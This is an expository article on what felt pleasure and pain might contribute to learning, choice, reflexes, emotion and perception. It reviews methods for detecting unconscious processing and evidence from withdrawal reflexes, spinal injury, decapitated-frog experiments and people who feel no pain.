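# What felt pleasure and pain might do: the possible functions of sentience in learning, choice, reflexes, emotion and perception

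## What would it mean for pleasure and pain to have a function?

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain, pleasure, hunger, fear and comfort. Biologists, psychologists and philosophers have proposed various things these experiences might do for animals, from teaching them what to avoid to helping them choose between food and safety. They disagree about whether the feelings themselves do any of this. Some of these processes seem to happen without feeling, and some philosophers hold that feelings have no effects at all.

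When a person touches a hot stove, receptors in the skin respond to the heat and send signals along the nerves. This is the start of nociception, the nervous system's detection and processing of harmful stimuli. The arm jerks back, and the hand hurts. A week later, the same person checks the dial before leaning on the stove. People ordinarily use the word "pain" for the whole episode, saying that pain made her pull away and taught her to be careful. These are two causal hypotheses, and either could be false. The signals from the skin might move the arm without any help from the feeling, and they might also leave a memory without it.

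Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025), in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, describe a philosophical zombie, an imaginary creature that behaves like a conscious being but feels nothing. It has the circuitry to register tissue damage and pull away from the source, and in human form it might even cry out that the burn hurt. They then consider its later behaviour. If learnt avoidance depends on the painfulness of pain, the zombie would withdraw its hand from a hot stove today but fail to avoid the stove tomorrow, and its behaviour would no longer match that of someone who feels. Feeling may therefore matter for one of these responses and not the other, so we should ask about each separately.

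The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), distinguishes a sensory element of pain, which presents an injury at some place on the body, from an affective element, which is its feeling very bad. Each can probably occur without the other. Some people with sepsis describe a feeling of impending doom that has no location. A drug that removed only the sense of where an injury is, and left the unpleasantness as strong as before, would be a poor painkiller. So a claim about what pain does may concern either element, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

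### Sentience, valence and affect

*Animal sentience* (Browning and Birch, 2022) distinguishes two senses in which authors use the word "sentience". In the broad sense, an animal is sentient if it has any subjective experience. Philosophers usually call this phenomenal consciousness. There is something it is like to be in such a state, even if the state is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. In the narrow sense, an animal is sentient only if some of its experiences feel good or bad. A creature that experienced colours and sounds but found none of them pleasant or unpleasant would be sentient only in the broad sense.

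Researchers still use "sentience" both broadly, for any felt experience, and narrowly, for felt pleasure and pain. *Neurobiological emergentism* argues for the broad sense because all experience is felt, including the sight of an object. Mellor (2019), in *Welfare-aligned Sentience*, also starts from the broad sense and coins the phrase in his title for animals whose experiences can be negative or positive. Fitch and colleagues treat the narrow sense as the occasional one. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Boundaries of Consideration*, shows that the choice matters in ethics. If only sentient beings have interests worthy of moral consideration, the broad sense includes more creatures than the narrow one. The choice also matters for function, since one author's theory of why sentience evolved may be about colour vision and another's about pain. The narrow sense suits a question about pleasure and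 pain, and the broad one already has a name, "phenomenal consciousness", so there is little reason to use "sentience" for both.

Valence is the positive or negative character of a state. Affect covers the states that have valence: pain, pleasure, hunger, thirst, emotions and moods. The term "affect" is useful because it is awkward to call pain and hunger emotions, even though they feel bad, as fear and grief do.

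The nature of valence is an open question, and the answer affects how to describe the evidence about function. Birch sets out three views, using the pleasure of eating as an example. On the first, the pleasure is a raw quality of the experience. On the second, which Peter Carruthers defends, the experience represents the food as good for the eater, without using concepts to do so. On the third, the experience has the content of a command, roughly "more of this". The views differ on whether valence can exist unfelt. If it is a raw quality of experience, unfelt valence makes no sense. If it is a representation of value, a person could have many such representations without being conscious of them, and could even unconsciously represent a food as good while consciously disliking it. The command view is compatible with either answer.

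Suppose an experiment showed that an evaluation guided someone's choice although the person felt nothing. Carruthers could say that unfelt valence guided the choice. A defender of the raw-quality view would say that some other state, with similar effects on motivation, guided it. Both would have to agree that feeling did not guide it. The claim that valence has a function is therefore weaker than the claim that felt valence has a function, and only the stronger claim is about what sentience does.

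### The proposed roles

Feeling might contribute to at least five kinds of task. The first is learning. Pain could lead an animal to avoid whatever came with it, such as a stove that burned it, and pleasure could lead it to approach. Some organisms that are not sentient can probably learn simple associations, so this role for feeling is most plausible in more complicated learning from experience.

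The second is ranking options. Someone who wants the last potato in a hot pan must weigh the pleasure of eating it against a likely burn to decide whether to reach for it. They could do this by comparing how much pleasure and pain they expect.

Feelings could also guide an animal's response to what is happening to it now. A walker with a stone in her shoe shifts her weight until her foot stops hurting, and a bitter taste makes a child spit. Reflexes, which seem to be unconscious, produce some of these responses. The case that feeling plays a role is stronger for responses that require weighing one thing against another.

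Emotion is the fourth role. Fear, anger and low mood tend to lead to different behaviour, and the conscious experience of each might help to produce that behaviour. Valence alone could not produce these differences. In the 1980s the psychologist James Russell analysed how people group twenty-eight emotion words by similarity, and found that the words formed a circle around two axes, valence and arousal (how energised or lethargic one feels). Fear and anger lie close together on both. If the feeling of fear helps to produce flight and the feeling of anger helps to produce attack, something more specific than valence and arousal must account for the difference.

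The last role is sensing objects and tracking where they are in space. Unlike the others, it concerns experience that is not affective. Seeing that the stove is to the left of the sink need not be pleasant or unpleasant. Strictly, this is a possible function of phenomenal consciousness, not of sentience in the narrow sense, but it raises the same question of whether the experience does anything.

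Humans may sometimes perform each of the five tasks unconsciously. A well-known candidate for unconscious perception is blindsight, in which people with damage to the primary visual cortex respond accurately to things they deny seeing. A list of the roles that feeling seems to play is therefore a list of hypotheses about what feeling contributes, and it can't be used to test which creatures feel.

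The list of five roles is also incomplete. Fitch and colleagues sort existing proposals by whether they concern the future, the present or the past. In the first group, which includes Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka's theory that consciousness supports an open-ended form of associative learning, the benefit comes when the animal meets the same situation again. The second group concerns the present moment, when an animal may be hungry, thirsty and under threat at once but can only do one thing. The third concerns the past. Daniel Dennett, for example, held that consciousness combines a selection of the recent past into a coherent experienced present, which none of the five roles covers. Fitch and his co-authors expect many of the proposals to be right, each about a different facet of consciousness.

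### Function now and function in the past

Biologists mean two things by "function". A causal-role function is what a trait does now in the system that has it. A selected-effect function is a past effect of the trait that explains why natural selection kept it. Fitch and colleagues explain the difference with feathers. In most living birds, wing feathers contribute to flight, and flight is also a large part of why they have the asymmetry and curvature that produce lift, so the two functions nearly coincide. The ostrich descends from birds that flew, but its wing feathers no longer do what selection shaped them to do, and may now help it regulate its temperature or display. Flight also cannot have been the first use of feathers, because fossils show that dinosaurs had them before powered flight evolved.

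Pain could have a history of the same kind. As a hypothetical example, it might have spread because it made injured animals lie still, and only later helped them learn. A psychologist who showed that pain helps people learn would then have found a causal-role function, but would have learnt little about why pain evolved. Claims that feeling helped to drive the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms more than 500 million years ago, are about selected effects, and they need evidence that laboratory studies of living people can't supply. For their purposes, Fitch and his co-authors accept either sort of function as an answer, provided that researchers make clear which one they mean.

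Down feathers keep a bird warm and crest feathers serve in courtship, so "what are feathers for?" has no single answer. "What is consciousness for?" may not have one either, and it is more promising to ask about a component, such as the role of valence in choices between competing needs. Feathers also enable flight only as part of a wing on a body built for flying. Likewise, a feeling might contribute to learning only in an animal that can remember what happened and act differently next time.

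Natural selection can act on an experience only if the experience changes what an animal does or what happens to it. An experience that changes neither could still exist as a by-product of something useful. Irina Mikhalevich, as summarised by Fitch and colleagues, points out that sensory experience might be an adaptation and affective experience its by-product, or the reverse.

### Accompanying, improving and being necessary

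Someone who says that pain is "for" learning may mean that feeling usually accompanies the learning, that feeling improves it, that feeling is necessary for it in humans, or that feeling is necessary for it in any possible system. Writers often fail to distinguish these four claims, and evidence for one may not support the next.

The stove example will show how each can hold while the next fails. Imagine a drug that removes the unpleasantness of a burn but leaves nociception, attention and everything else unchanged. (Real drugs are unlikely to be so selective.) Suppose that people who have never touched a hot stove take it and learn to avoid the stove exactly as fast as everyone else. Pain would then accompany the learning every time in people without the drug, but contribute nothing to it. The signal from the skin would cause both the feeling and the change in memory, and the feeling would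 play no part in changing the memory.

Now suppose that people on the drug do learn, but need three burns where others need one. In that case, the feeling improves learning, but humans can still learn without it.

Suppose instead that they never learn, however often they burn themselves. In that case, humans need the feeling to learn caution from injury. But a simple robot could have a heat sensor and a rule that lowers the stored score of whatever action it took just before the sensor passed a threshold. After a burn or two, it would avoid the stove. If the robot feels nothing, feeling is necessary for this task in humans but not in general, just as birds need feathers to fly but bats, insects and helicopters don't.

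No experiment on humans could establish the fourth claim, which needs an argument about every system that could do the task. Much depends on how we describe the task. Very simple machinery can avoid a place where damage occurred. Only a creature that feels can avoid the place because it hurt, but that is true by definition and doesn't show what feeling adds. The claim is worth arguing about for tasks between these two, such as drawing many different lessons from one bad experience, because it is less obvious what a system without feeling could do there.

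The stronger of the four claims do not always imply the weaker ones. For example, a feeling could improve a task when it occurs but occur too rarely to be a usual part of the task. The most important distinction in practice is between improving a task and being necessary for it, because natural selection requires only improvement. Fitch and colleagues say it is enough for the functional aspects of consciousness to work better, on average and over the long run, than unconscious versions of the same processing. Feeling may therefore have evolved to help with tasks that people can also do unconsciously. Blindsight is evidence against the claim that visual experience is necessary for every accurate response to a visible object, but not against the claim that people who see the object respond better.

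The opposite mistake is to infer that feeling contributes to a behaviour or ability merely because it accompanies it. Fitch and colleagues count the disordered behaviour that goes with disturbances of consciousness, such as schizophrenia and dementia, as *prima facie* evidence that consciousness has functions. However, these conditions also change the brain, and the changes could disturb experience and behaviour separately, just as the heat signal in the first version of the drug case produced the feeling and the memory separately. On its own, the observation supports only the claim that the two go together. To show that feeling improves learning from a burn, or that humans cannot learn from one without it, researchers would have to compare people who feel the burn with people who do not, while the same signal leaves the skin in both groups. They would also need a way to establish that the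 second group felt nothing.

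## How can one tell that something was done without experience?

Much of the research on this problem uses vision, because it is easier to stop someone from seeing a picture than to stop a burn from hurting. In the contrastive method, researchers present similar pictures with and without the person's awareness, and compare behaviour or brain activity in the two conditions. If people perform a task equally well in both, they did not need to see the picture to do it. In *Towards a comparative science of emotion*, Paul, Sher and colleagues (2020) identify two assumptions behind the method. The first is that researchers can tell conscious from unconscious processing, which is hard even with simple stimuli and healthy adults. The second is that they can distinguish the brain activity that goes with consciousness from the earlier activity that makes it possible and the later activity that follows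 from it, such as preparing a response.

### Hiding a picture

In a typical masking experiment, a digit called the prime appears on a screen for perhaps 10 or 20 milliseconds. A pattern, the mask, follows almost at once, and if the timing is right, people report seeing only the mask. Then a second digit, the target, appears for long enough to be seen clearly. The participant presses one key if the target is larger than five and another if it is smaller. If people respond faster to an 8 after a hidden 9 than after a hidden 2, their brains must have registered something about the prime.

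*Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* (Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen. The prime sets off a fast wave of activity that runs forward from visual areas to areas that prepare movements. Masking seems to depend on slower signals that run the other way, so the wave may begin to prepare a response before the mask can interfere.

Continuous flash suppression can hide a picture for much longer. The experimenter shows the picture to one eye and rapidly changing patterns to the other. The person usually sees only the patterns until the picture eventually breaks through. Researchers can measure how long that takes, or remove the picture earlier and look for an effect on a visible target. *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) discusses an experiment in which Sklar and colleagues hid sums such as "9 − 3 − 4 =" for about two seconds and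 then showed a digit for people to read aloud. People were slightly quicker when the digit was the correct answer, and Sklar and colleagues concluded that people can subtract unconsciously.

### Denying that one saw it, and guessing at chance

Neither technique guarantees that the person sees nothing, so researchers have to check. In a subjective test, they ask people whether they saw the stimulus, or how clearly. In an objective test, they ask a question with a right answer, such as whether the hidden digit was larger than five, and make people guess if they don't know. If people do no better than chance, researchers count them as unaware of the stimulus.

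Subjective and objective tests can lead to opposite conclusions about the same person. In the 1880s Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow pressed two slightly different weights on people's fingers and asked which was heavier. People did better than chance even when they rated their confidence at zero. *New methods, old questions* (2025) explains that such a result counts as evidence of unconscious perception for someone who relies on subjective tests, but as evidence of awareness for someone who relies on objective ones.

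One reason to distrust the subjective test is that people differ in how strong an impression they need before they will say "I saw it". This is their response criterion. Their sensitivity is how well their answers distinguish trials with a stimulus from trials without one. To separate the two, researchers include catch trials, on which they show nothing. Suppose that a bold observer says "yes" on 69% of trials with a shape and on 31% of catch trials, while a cautious observer says "yes" on 31% and 7%. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment of such judgements, measures sensitivity as

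d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The hit rate is the proportion of "yes" answers when there is a shape, and the false-alarm rate is the proportion when there is none. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 69% becomes about 0.5, 31% about −0.5 and 7% about −1.5. For the bold observer, d′ is 0.5 − (−0.5), and for the cautious one it is −0.5 − (−1.5), so both have a d′ of 1. The two observers detect the shape equally well, but the cautious one is more than twice as likely to deny seeing it. A researcher who believed every denial would find more unconscious perception in the cautious observer.

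*Studying unconscious processing* (Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues, 2025) reports what 32 researchers with differing views could agree on about such tests. Most preferred a four-point scale of "no experience", "brief glimpse", "almost clear" and "clear", and 85% thought that a "brief glimpse" should not count as unaware. The minority replied that someone may glimpse a face without experiencing its expression, and the expression may be what matters. The scale lets people report a faint impression, but they still have to decide what counts as a glimpse.

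Objective tests can also make people look less aware or more aware than they were. If the question is too hard, people may fail it despite having seen what influenced them. For example, someone might see a pair of eyes but be unable to say whether the face was male or female. People may also stop trying when they can hardly ever see the stimulus. On the other hand, unconscious processing might help them guess correctly, which would make them look too aware. Micher, Mazenko and Lamy (2024), in *Unconscious Processing Contaminates Objective Measures of Conscious Perception*, argue that it does. A prime that people rated as invisible affected only their fast responses, while a prime they saw affected slow responses too. This difference is some evidence that people who denied seeing the prime were right.

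Stockart and colleagues recommend using both tests, on every trial where possible, and acknowledge that nobody has a definitive way to decide between them when their results conflict. The philosopher Ian Phillips predicts in *Better methods won't achieve consensus in consciousness science* that deep disagreement would persist even if everyone followed this advice. Some theorists also hold that people experience more than they can report, which would mean that even someone who fails both tests may have experienced something.

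Asking people more questions can also change the behaviour under study. Schmidt and colleagues describe an experiment in which people responded to the target, identified the prime and rated its visibility, doing either one task at a time or all three on every trial. People responded to the target about 160 milliseconds later when they did all three tasks than when they did one. Lengthening the interval between prime and mask increased the prime's influence when people did one task, but decreased it when they did all three.

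### People wrongly counted as unaware

A score at chance on one test does not show that a person's true ability is at chance. Suppose that 100 people can all detect a hidden stimulus well enough to be right on 60% of two-choice trials. Each takes a test of 40 trials. They will get 24 right on average, but some will be unlucky. The probability that a given person gets 20 or fewer right is

P(X ≤ 20) = Σₖ₌₀²⁰ C(40, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4⁴⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.13.

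About 13 of the 100 will therefore score 50% or less, even though they detect the stimulus as well as the other 87 do and would average 60% if they took the test again. A researcher who keeps only those 13 and finds that the stimulus affected their behaviour may conclude, without good evidence, that it did so unconsciously.

Shanks argues that regression to the mean undermines dozens of studies that picked out "unaware" people or trials after collecting the data. He demonstrated it with data from 40 people who had searched for a letter T among Ls. Some arrangements came up repeatedly, always with the T in the same place, and people became faster at those. Afterwards they saw the arrangements without the T and had to say which quarter of the screen it belonged in. Fourteen people scored at or below the chance level of 25%, although they had been about 116 milliseconds faster on repeated arrangements.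 On a second round of the same test, nine of the fourteen improved, two got worse and three stayed the same. Their average score rose by eight percentage points, so their low first scores were partly bad luck.

The hidden sums have a similar problem. In the experiment that Shanks reanalysed, 34 of the 42 participants scored above chance when they had to say whether the first digit of the sum was odd or even. Sklar and colleagues excluded 25 people as aware and found an effect of about 15 milliseconds in the remaining 17. Shanks used the formula

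expected z(effect) = r × z(awareness),

where each z is now a group's distance from the overall average in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between effect and awareness. With r at about 0.2, the formula predicts an effect of about 7 milliseconds in people selected for low awareness scores, even if a single process produced both the effect and the awareness. That lies just inside the margin of error around 15. The data therefore don't rule out unconscious subtraction, but they give little reason to believe in it.

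Testing a whole group avoids the selection, but a short test may miss awareness. Shanks cites a pooled analysis of 67 experiments on searches like the one for the letter T. None had found significant awareness by itself, but together they showed a small, reliable amount. The average test had only about a 20% chance of detecting awareness when it was present.

If researchers select people, Shanks recommends using one half of an awareness test (such as the odd-numbered trials) to choose them and the other half to check that they are still at chance. It would be better not to select at all. *The Subliminal Threshold Estimation Procedure (STEP)* (Elbaz, Yaron and Mudrik, 2025) offers a way to set the stimulus below each person's threshold. *Increasing power for detecting awareness* (2026) proposes two tests that are better at detecting remaining awareness in a group.

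Schmidt and colleagues raise another objection to selecting trials on which people say they saw nothing. Suppose someone judges whether a hidden arrow points left or right and rates how clearly she saw it. On each trial her evidence falls somewhere between "clearly left" and "clearly right", and she gives the lowest rating when it falls near the middle. Even if she is good at telling the arrows apart, she will have some trials like that. Selecting these trials picks out moments when she leaned neither way, but does not show that the arrow was undetectable under those conditions.

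Some researchers prefer to look for a manipulation that changes awareness of a stimulus and its effect on behaviour in opposite directions. With some masks, a longer interval between prime and mask makes the prime harder to identify but increases its influence on responses. If conscious perception alone produced that influence, the influence should weaken as the prime becomes harder to identify. This method works even if people see the prime on some trials. Stockart and colleagues reply that some models with a single process can produce the same pattern, and that researchers have so far found it mainly with simple stimuli. The method may therefore be of limited use for studying complicated learning or choices.

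### Unaware of the cue, the link or the feeling

Suppose an experimenter plays a tone just before blowing a puff of air into someone's eye, and after a while the person blinks at the tone. This learning might be unconscious in three different ways. The tone might be too quiet for the person to hear. The person might hear the tone and feel the puff but never notice that one predicts the other. Or the puff might not feel unpleasant, although the eye and brain respond to it as usual.

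Only the last case tests whether learning needs felt displeasure. In the other two, the puff is still unpleasant. Learning in those cases would show that people can learn from a cue they did not hear or a connection they did not notice, but the unpleasantness may still have caused the learning. Similarly, someone might learn to pull back from the stove at a warning light that flashed too briefly to see, but that would not show that they could have learned without the burns hurting.

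Most experiments on unconscious processes do not remove pleasant or unpleasant feelings. Stockart and colleagues estimate that most of this research uses stimuli that people do not consciously perceive. In learning experiments, the hidden stimulus is usually the cue, and people fully experience the reward or punishment. Other experiments test whether people are aware of a relationship between things they can perceive. In the search for the letter T, everyone could see the letters, and the question was whether people knew that the arrangements predicted the T's position. Writers often group these two kinds of experiment together. *The Challenge of Inferring Unconscious Mental Processes* gives as examples of one research design a briefly shown angry face and a good decision strategy that people may be unable to describe. An angry face that someone does not see might still make them uneasy,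 and they would then feel the unease without knowing its cause.

An experiment on unfelt affect would be harder to run. An experimenter knows whether a hidden digit was larger than five and can mark the answer right or wrong, but has no independent way to check whether a puff of air felt unpleasant. Correctly saying whether the puff was strong or weak would show only that the person had sensed its strength, not that they minded it. Birch makes a similar distinction between the sensory and affective elements of pain. The evidence would have to come mainly from subjective reports, and a cautious person may call a mildly unpleasant puff "neutral".

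Paul and colleagues describe other weaknesses in reports of feelings. Some people are poor at recognising their emotions, others lie about them, and memory can distort later reports. Bodily measures can't replace reports, because the components of an emotion are only loosely coordinated. We can't be sure from a racing heart or a calm face what, if anything, someone felt.

### When there is no report

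When a person who understood the question says "I saw nothing," the answer is imperfect evidence that they had no experience. An animal or young infant that gives no report has not denied having one. Paul and colleagues call verbal report the gold standard for measuring felt emotion in healthy adults. They point out that with animals, we don't know whether the species is conscious at all or, if it is, what a given animal feels.

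Training can partly make up for an animal's inability to report what it experiences. Fitch and colleagues describe monkeys that had learned to hold a button whenever they saw a face. Experimenters then showed a face to one eye and a house to the other. People shown such images report that the two alternate, and the monkeys held and released the button in a similar pattern, with similar changes in brain activity. This is good evidence that something in the monkeys' perception alternated. But a button press can substitute for a report only if the animal presses because of what it experiences, and an unconscious process might also learn to control the button. A monkey that fails to press may have seen nothing, lost interest or not learned the task. The same problem arises with infants too young to talk, who are harder to train.

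The absence of a report can be misleading in patients. Some people with brain damage are still aware even though they do not respond to anything a doctor says or does. A patient who cannot move or speak cannot report an experience but may still have one. Fitch and colleagues cite such cases as a reason to seek better accounts of what consciousness does.

### When the effect disappears

If a visible digit influences people's responses and a hidden one does not, the difference may be due to signal strength rather than awareness, because hiding a digit also weakens the signal it produces in the brain. A researcher who wants to be certain that people guess at chance may suppress the digit so strongly that too little of the signal is left to have any effect. Many unconscious effects are also small, so a small study can easily miss them.

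Some researchers therefore keep the stimulus the same, at a strength where people see it on some trials and miss it on others. This removes the physical difference, but the researchers must then sort trials by what people say they saw, which has the problems already described. Earlier brain activity also remains a problem. A lapse of attention might stop someone from seeing the digit and, separately, from responding to it. The digit's influence would then disappear whenever awareness did, even if awareness contributed nothing to it.

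A statistically non-significant result does not by itself show that there is no effect. For showing that people are at chance on an awareness test, Stockart and colleagues recommend Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit no effect and an effect of the expected size, or equivalence tests, which check whether any effect is smaller than a size researchers have chosen as negligible. A claim that a hidden stimulus did nothing needs the same support. Even a convincing null result applies only to that stimulus, hidden in that way. To argue that a task requires awareness, researchers would want to show that people fail it when the stimulus is hidden in several different ways, and to have separate evidence that enough of the signal reached the brain for the task to be possible.

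## Which responses to harm happen without pain?

The nerves that make a limb pull away from danger run from the skin to the spinal cord and back out to the muscles, without passing through the brain. If an accident severs the cord higher up, the limb may still pull away from a pinprick that the person does not feel.

### From the skin to the muscle

Nociceptors, the nerve cells that detect harmful stimuli, respond to extreme temperatures, strong pressure and damaging chemicals. When a hand touches a hot stove, their fibres carry signals into the spinal cord. The signals excite intermediate neurons there, which excite the motor neurons that bend the arm and inhibit those that straighten it. *Assessing signs of central sensitization* places the whole circuit of this withdrawal reflex in the spinal cord. Other neurons carry the signals up to the brain, and the feeling of pain depends on them.

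Aδ fibres, which have a thin insulating sheath, carry signals at about 15 metres per second, while C fibres, which have none, carry them at about 1 metre per second, according to *Somatotopic Representation of Second Pain in the Primary Somatosensory Cortex*. Over a metre of nerve, a signal takes about 67 milliseconds in an Aδ fibre and about a second in a C fibre. This is why a single burn can cause a quick pricking pain and then a slower burning one.

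Thorell, Mahns and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental nerve block study on painful withdrawal reflex responses in humans*, timed the withdrawal reflex in healthy volunteers. They gave bursts of five very short shocks through two fine needles under the skin of the sole, and recorded electrical activity in the muscle at the front of the shin. In 198 reflexes from 22 people, the muscle responded 65 to 137 milliseconds after the shock, averaging 91. Six people also pressed a button as soon as they felt pain, which took about 259 milliseconds. Responses to heat are slower. In *Thermal Detection Thresholds of Aδ- and C-Fibre Afferents*, Churyukanov, Plaghki and colleagues (2012) heated small spots on the back of the hand with a laser, and people pressed a button when they noticed the heat, whether or not it hurt. Their reaction times clustered around 459 milliseconds for the faster nerve fibres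 and 961 for the slower ones.

Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues (2025) write in *The value of consciousness* that it is widely known that the hand leaves the stove before the burning feeling begins. The measurements support this only indirectly, because nobody can time the feeling itself. Someone who presses a button has already felt the pain, decided to respond and moved a finger, so the pain must have started some time before 259 milliseconds. The shocks in the button test were also much weaker than those that set off the reflex, and people generally react faster to stronger stimuli. The muscle probably does act first, but cases in which the reflex or the pain occurs alone provide better evidence.

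### Reflexes without pain, and pain without reflexes

The reflex and pain usually occur together. In the shock experiment, the median current needed was 2.0 milliamps for the weakest pain and 13.5 for the reflex, so almost every shock that moved the foot also hurt. Thorell and her co-authors conclude that the reflex did not occur before people felt pain, which is true of the strength of the shock but doesn't show which came first in time. Some researchers use the reflex as an objective measure of pain. *Integration of bilateral nociceptive inputs tunes spinal and cerebral responses* reports correlations of 0.62 to 0.81 between the thresholds for reflex and pain, but a single signal from the skin could produce both without either causing the other.

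Thorell and colleagues then inflated a cuff around the ankle, which stops the fastest nerve fibres from conducting before it affects the slower ones. The reflex disappeared in every participant and did not return even at twice the current. Shocks of the strength that had previously set off the reflex still hurt, and pain ratings did not reliably fall, even though the foot no longer withdrew.

The withdrawal reflex also seems to happen without pain. Thorell, Ydrefors and colleagues (2023), in *Investigations into an overlooked early component of painful nociceptive withdrawal reflex responses*, gave shocks to 20 healthy women and 20 women with fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread, lasting pain. They recorded 445 reflexes, and for 63 of them the women rated the shock below "just noticeable pain". Healthy women accounted for 58 of these, about a quarter of the reflexes in that group.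 However, the next rating down was "unpleasantness", so some of these shocks may have felt bad without being painful. *The flexion synergy, mother of all synergies* gives an example without this problem, in which shocks that people can barely feel set off the reflex while they walk on a treadmill. But such weak shocks excite touch fibres, so the movement may not be a response to harm.

Pain can also vary while the withdrawal reflex stays the same. *Automated Nociceptive Withdrawal Reflex Measurements Reveal Normal Reflex Thresholds* reports that people with fibromyalgia have normal thresholds for the reflex but rate their pain higher than other people do. Whatever makes their pain worse probably acts outside the reflex circuit.

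### Below an injury to the spinal cord

In the early twentieth century, the physiologist Charles Sherrington studied withdrawal in animals whose spinal cords he had cut off from the brain. A harmful stimulus to one leg made that leg bend and the opposite leg straighten, as it would have to do to support the animal's weight. Stimulation could also cause stepping movements. The cord can therefore coordinate several limbs without the brain.

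Unlike Sherrington's animals, people with spinal injuries can say what they feel. If the injury is complete, a person feels nothing when a doctor pricks their foot, but the foot may still pull away. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that reviewed possible signs of sentience in invertebrates, notes that spinal reflexes continue without conscious perception in people paralysed from the neck down. It also mentions withdrawal in comatose patients, but this is weaker evidence because some of them may still be aware. When the spinal cord is severed, signals from the foot cannot reach the brain, and the brain cannot send commands to the leg. Withdrawal therefore does not require the pain that the person would normally report.

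Pain might still influence the withdrawal reflex in someone whose spinal cord is intact. Thorell and colleagues note that stress, anticipation, distraction and emotion can all modify the reflex, and a cook can hold on to a hot dish long enough to put it down. The brain can therefore strengthen or restrain the reflex, but we can't tell from these effects whether feelings are involved.

### The frog that wiped away acid

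All this assumes that the spinal cord has no feelings of its own, which the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger disputed in 1853. *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog* (Klein 2016) describes his best-known experiment. The experimenter destroys a frog's brain but leaves its spinal cord, hangs it from a hook and touches its thigh with paper dipped in acid. The frog wipes the acid away with a foot. The experimenter rinses off the acid, waits five minutes, amputates that foot and applies the acid again. The frog typically uses another foot, or rubs its thigh against any surface within reach, rather than just waving its stump. Pflüger took this choice of a new means to the same end as a sign of consciousness, and inferred that the spinal cord can be conscious when separated from the brain.

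The philosopher Rudolf Lotze replied that the frog's nervous system had learned these movements while it still had a brain and was now repeating them mechanically. (Even an isolated spinal cord can learn to some extent.) But brainless frogs also cope with situations they are unlikely to have met before. If an experimenter lays one on its back, holds a leg straight up and puts acid on it, the frog raises the other leg into the same odd position and wipes the acid off. To explain this, Lotze would have to allow for a general skill at reaching places on the skin, which could be just as mechanical as a fixed movement.

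Physiologists also had to establish how much of the brain each experimenter had removed. A frog that has lost only its cerebral hemispheres will hop around a barrier towards a window when someone irritates its legs. If the cut is below the medulla, the lowest part of the brain, the frog cannot breathe or turn itself over. Yet in 1871 William Rutherford reported that such a frog still finds another way to wipe off acid after losing the foot it would normally use. The spinal cord can therefore produce the behaviour that impressed Pflüger.

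George Henry Lewes, an English critic and physiologist who took Pflüger's side, was confident that he could find in a brainless frog any behaviour we count as a sign of feeling in a healthy one. He argued that we must then say either that both frogs feel or that we have no evidence that either does. Thomas Huxley agreed that the brainless frog acts purposively, but denied that purposive action shows consciousness. He thought a frog's spinal cord unlikely to be conscious because a man's is not. He admitted that he could not logically refute someone who held that a man's cord below an injury is conscious but unable to communicate this to the brain.

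Klein argues that no experiment ever settled the dispute, because each side could fit every new result to its own assumption about what behaviour reveals. Physiologists came to agree with Huxley because mechanical explanations of reflexes led to much successful research. Even if the cord did have a separate feeling, it would not be the pain that a person reports, so the reports of people with spinal injuries would still show that their own pain is not needed for withdrawal. The frog also shows that a response can change to suit the circumstances without a brain. The mechanism may be simple. While acid remains on the skin, the nociceptors keep firing, and the excitation might spread through the cord until some other movement removes the acid.

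### Resting and guarding

If pain arrives too late to pull the hand away, its main function may be to change what the animal does afterwards. In 1979 the neuroscientist Patrick Wall argued that pain corresponds poorly to injury and has more in common with hunger and thirst than with sight or hearing. Pain makes an injured animal rest and look after itself, much as hunger makes an animal look for food. A year later the psychologists Robert Bolles and Michael Fanselow distinguished between defence, when a threatened animal must flee, freeze or fight, and a later period of recuperation. They proposed that fear suppresses pain during defence, since an animal that stopped to lick an injured leg would be easy prey. Once the danger has passed, pain returns and makes the animal rest. This would explain why some soldiers and accident victims feel little pain from a serious wound until they reach safety.

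Rethink Priorities regards guarding, limping and wound care over hours or days as better evidence of felt pain than rapid withdrawal. It observes that people go on using an injured limb for some activities, avoid others that would aggravate the injury, and change how they move while doing the rest. They continually adjust this behaviour according to how much it hurts. Someone with a sprained ankle, for example, puts less weight on it, takes the stairs one at a time and gives up running for a few weeks.

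Quick responses to harm also seem to occur without lasting protection in other animals. In 1984 Eisemann and colleagues wrote that they knew of no insect that limped after a leg injury, and that insects carried on as normal even after losing parts of their bodies. More recent experiments have found that honeybees, cockroaches and fruit flies groom themselves after harmful stimuli, but Rethink Priorities thinks it unclear whether this is wound care. Hermit crabs flinch at one strength of shock and leave their shells at another, so different responses to the same kind of harm can have different thresholds.

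Lasting protection might still be partly unconscious. After an injury, neurons in the spinal cord can become more excitable, which can make it easier to trigger withdrawal around the wound. An animal might protect a cut paw for days because its reflexes had become more sensitive. This might also explain why a person with a sprained ankle pulls her foot back when someone brushes against it, though not why she takes the lift instead of the stairs. To find out how much of the protection depends on feeling, we would want to see what people do when they can't feel pain.

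### People who feel no pain

Some people are born unable to feel pain. As children they may bite their tongues and lips, burn themselves and walk on broken bones. Wall and the psychologist Ronald Melzack describe a Canadian student who had bitten off the tip of her tongue as a child and burned herself badly by kneeling on a hot radiator. As an adult she had severe joint damage, which her doctors attributed to her failure to shift her weight when standing or turn over in her sleep. She died at 29 after infections that no one could control.

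Such cases show how much protection people lose along with the capacity for pain. They do not show that the feeling itself provided the protection, because these people usually lack more than the feeling. In some inherited forms, the nociceptors never develop. In others, the nociceptors lack a working version of a channel that they need in order to fire. The spinal cord then also receives little or no warning, so the person may lose withdrawal reflexes as well as pain. The imaginary drug, by contrast, removes only the unpleasantness of a burn.

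Most people turn over several times a night and remember no pain in the morning. If signals from the joints normally make them turn, those signals may work without being felt, and their absence could explain the harm to the student's joints. Conscious discomfort more plausibly explains why an awake person gets up from a hot radiator and stays off it. But the student lacked both the feeling and the signal that causes it, so even here her case can't show which of the two matters.

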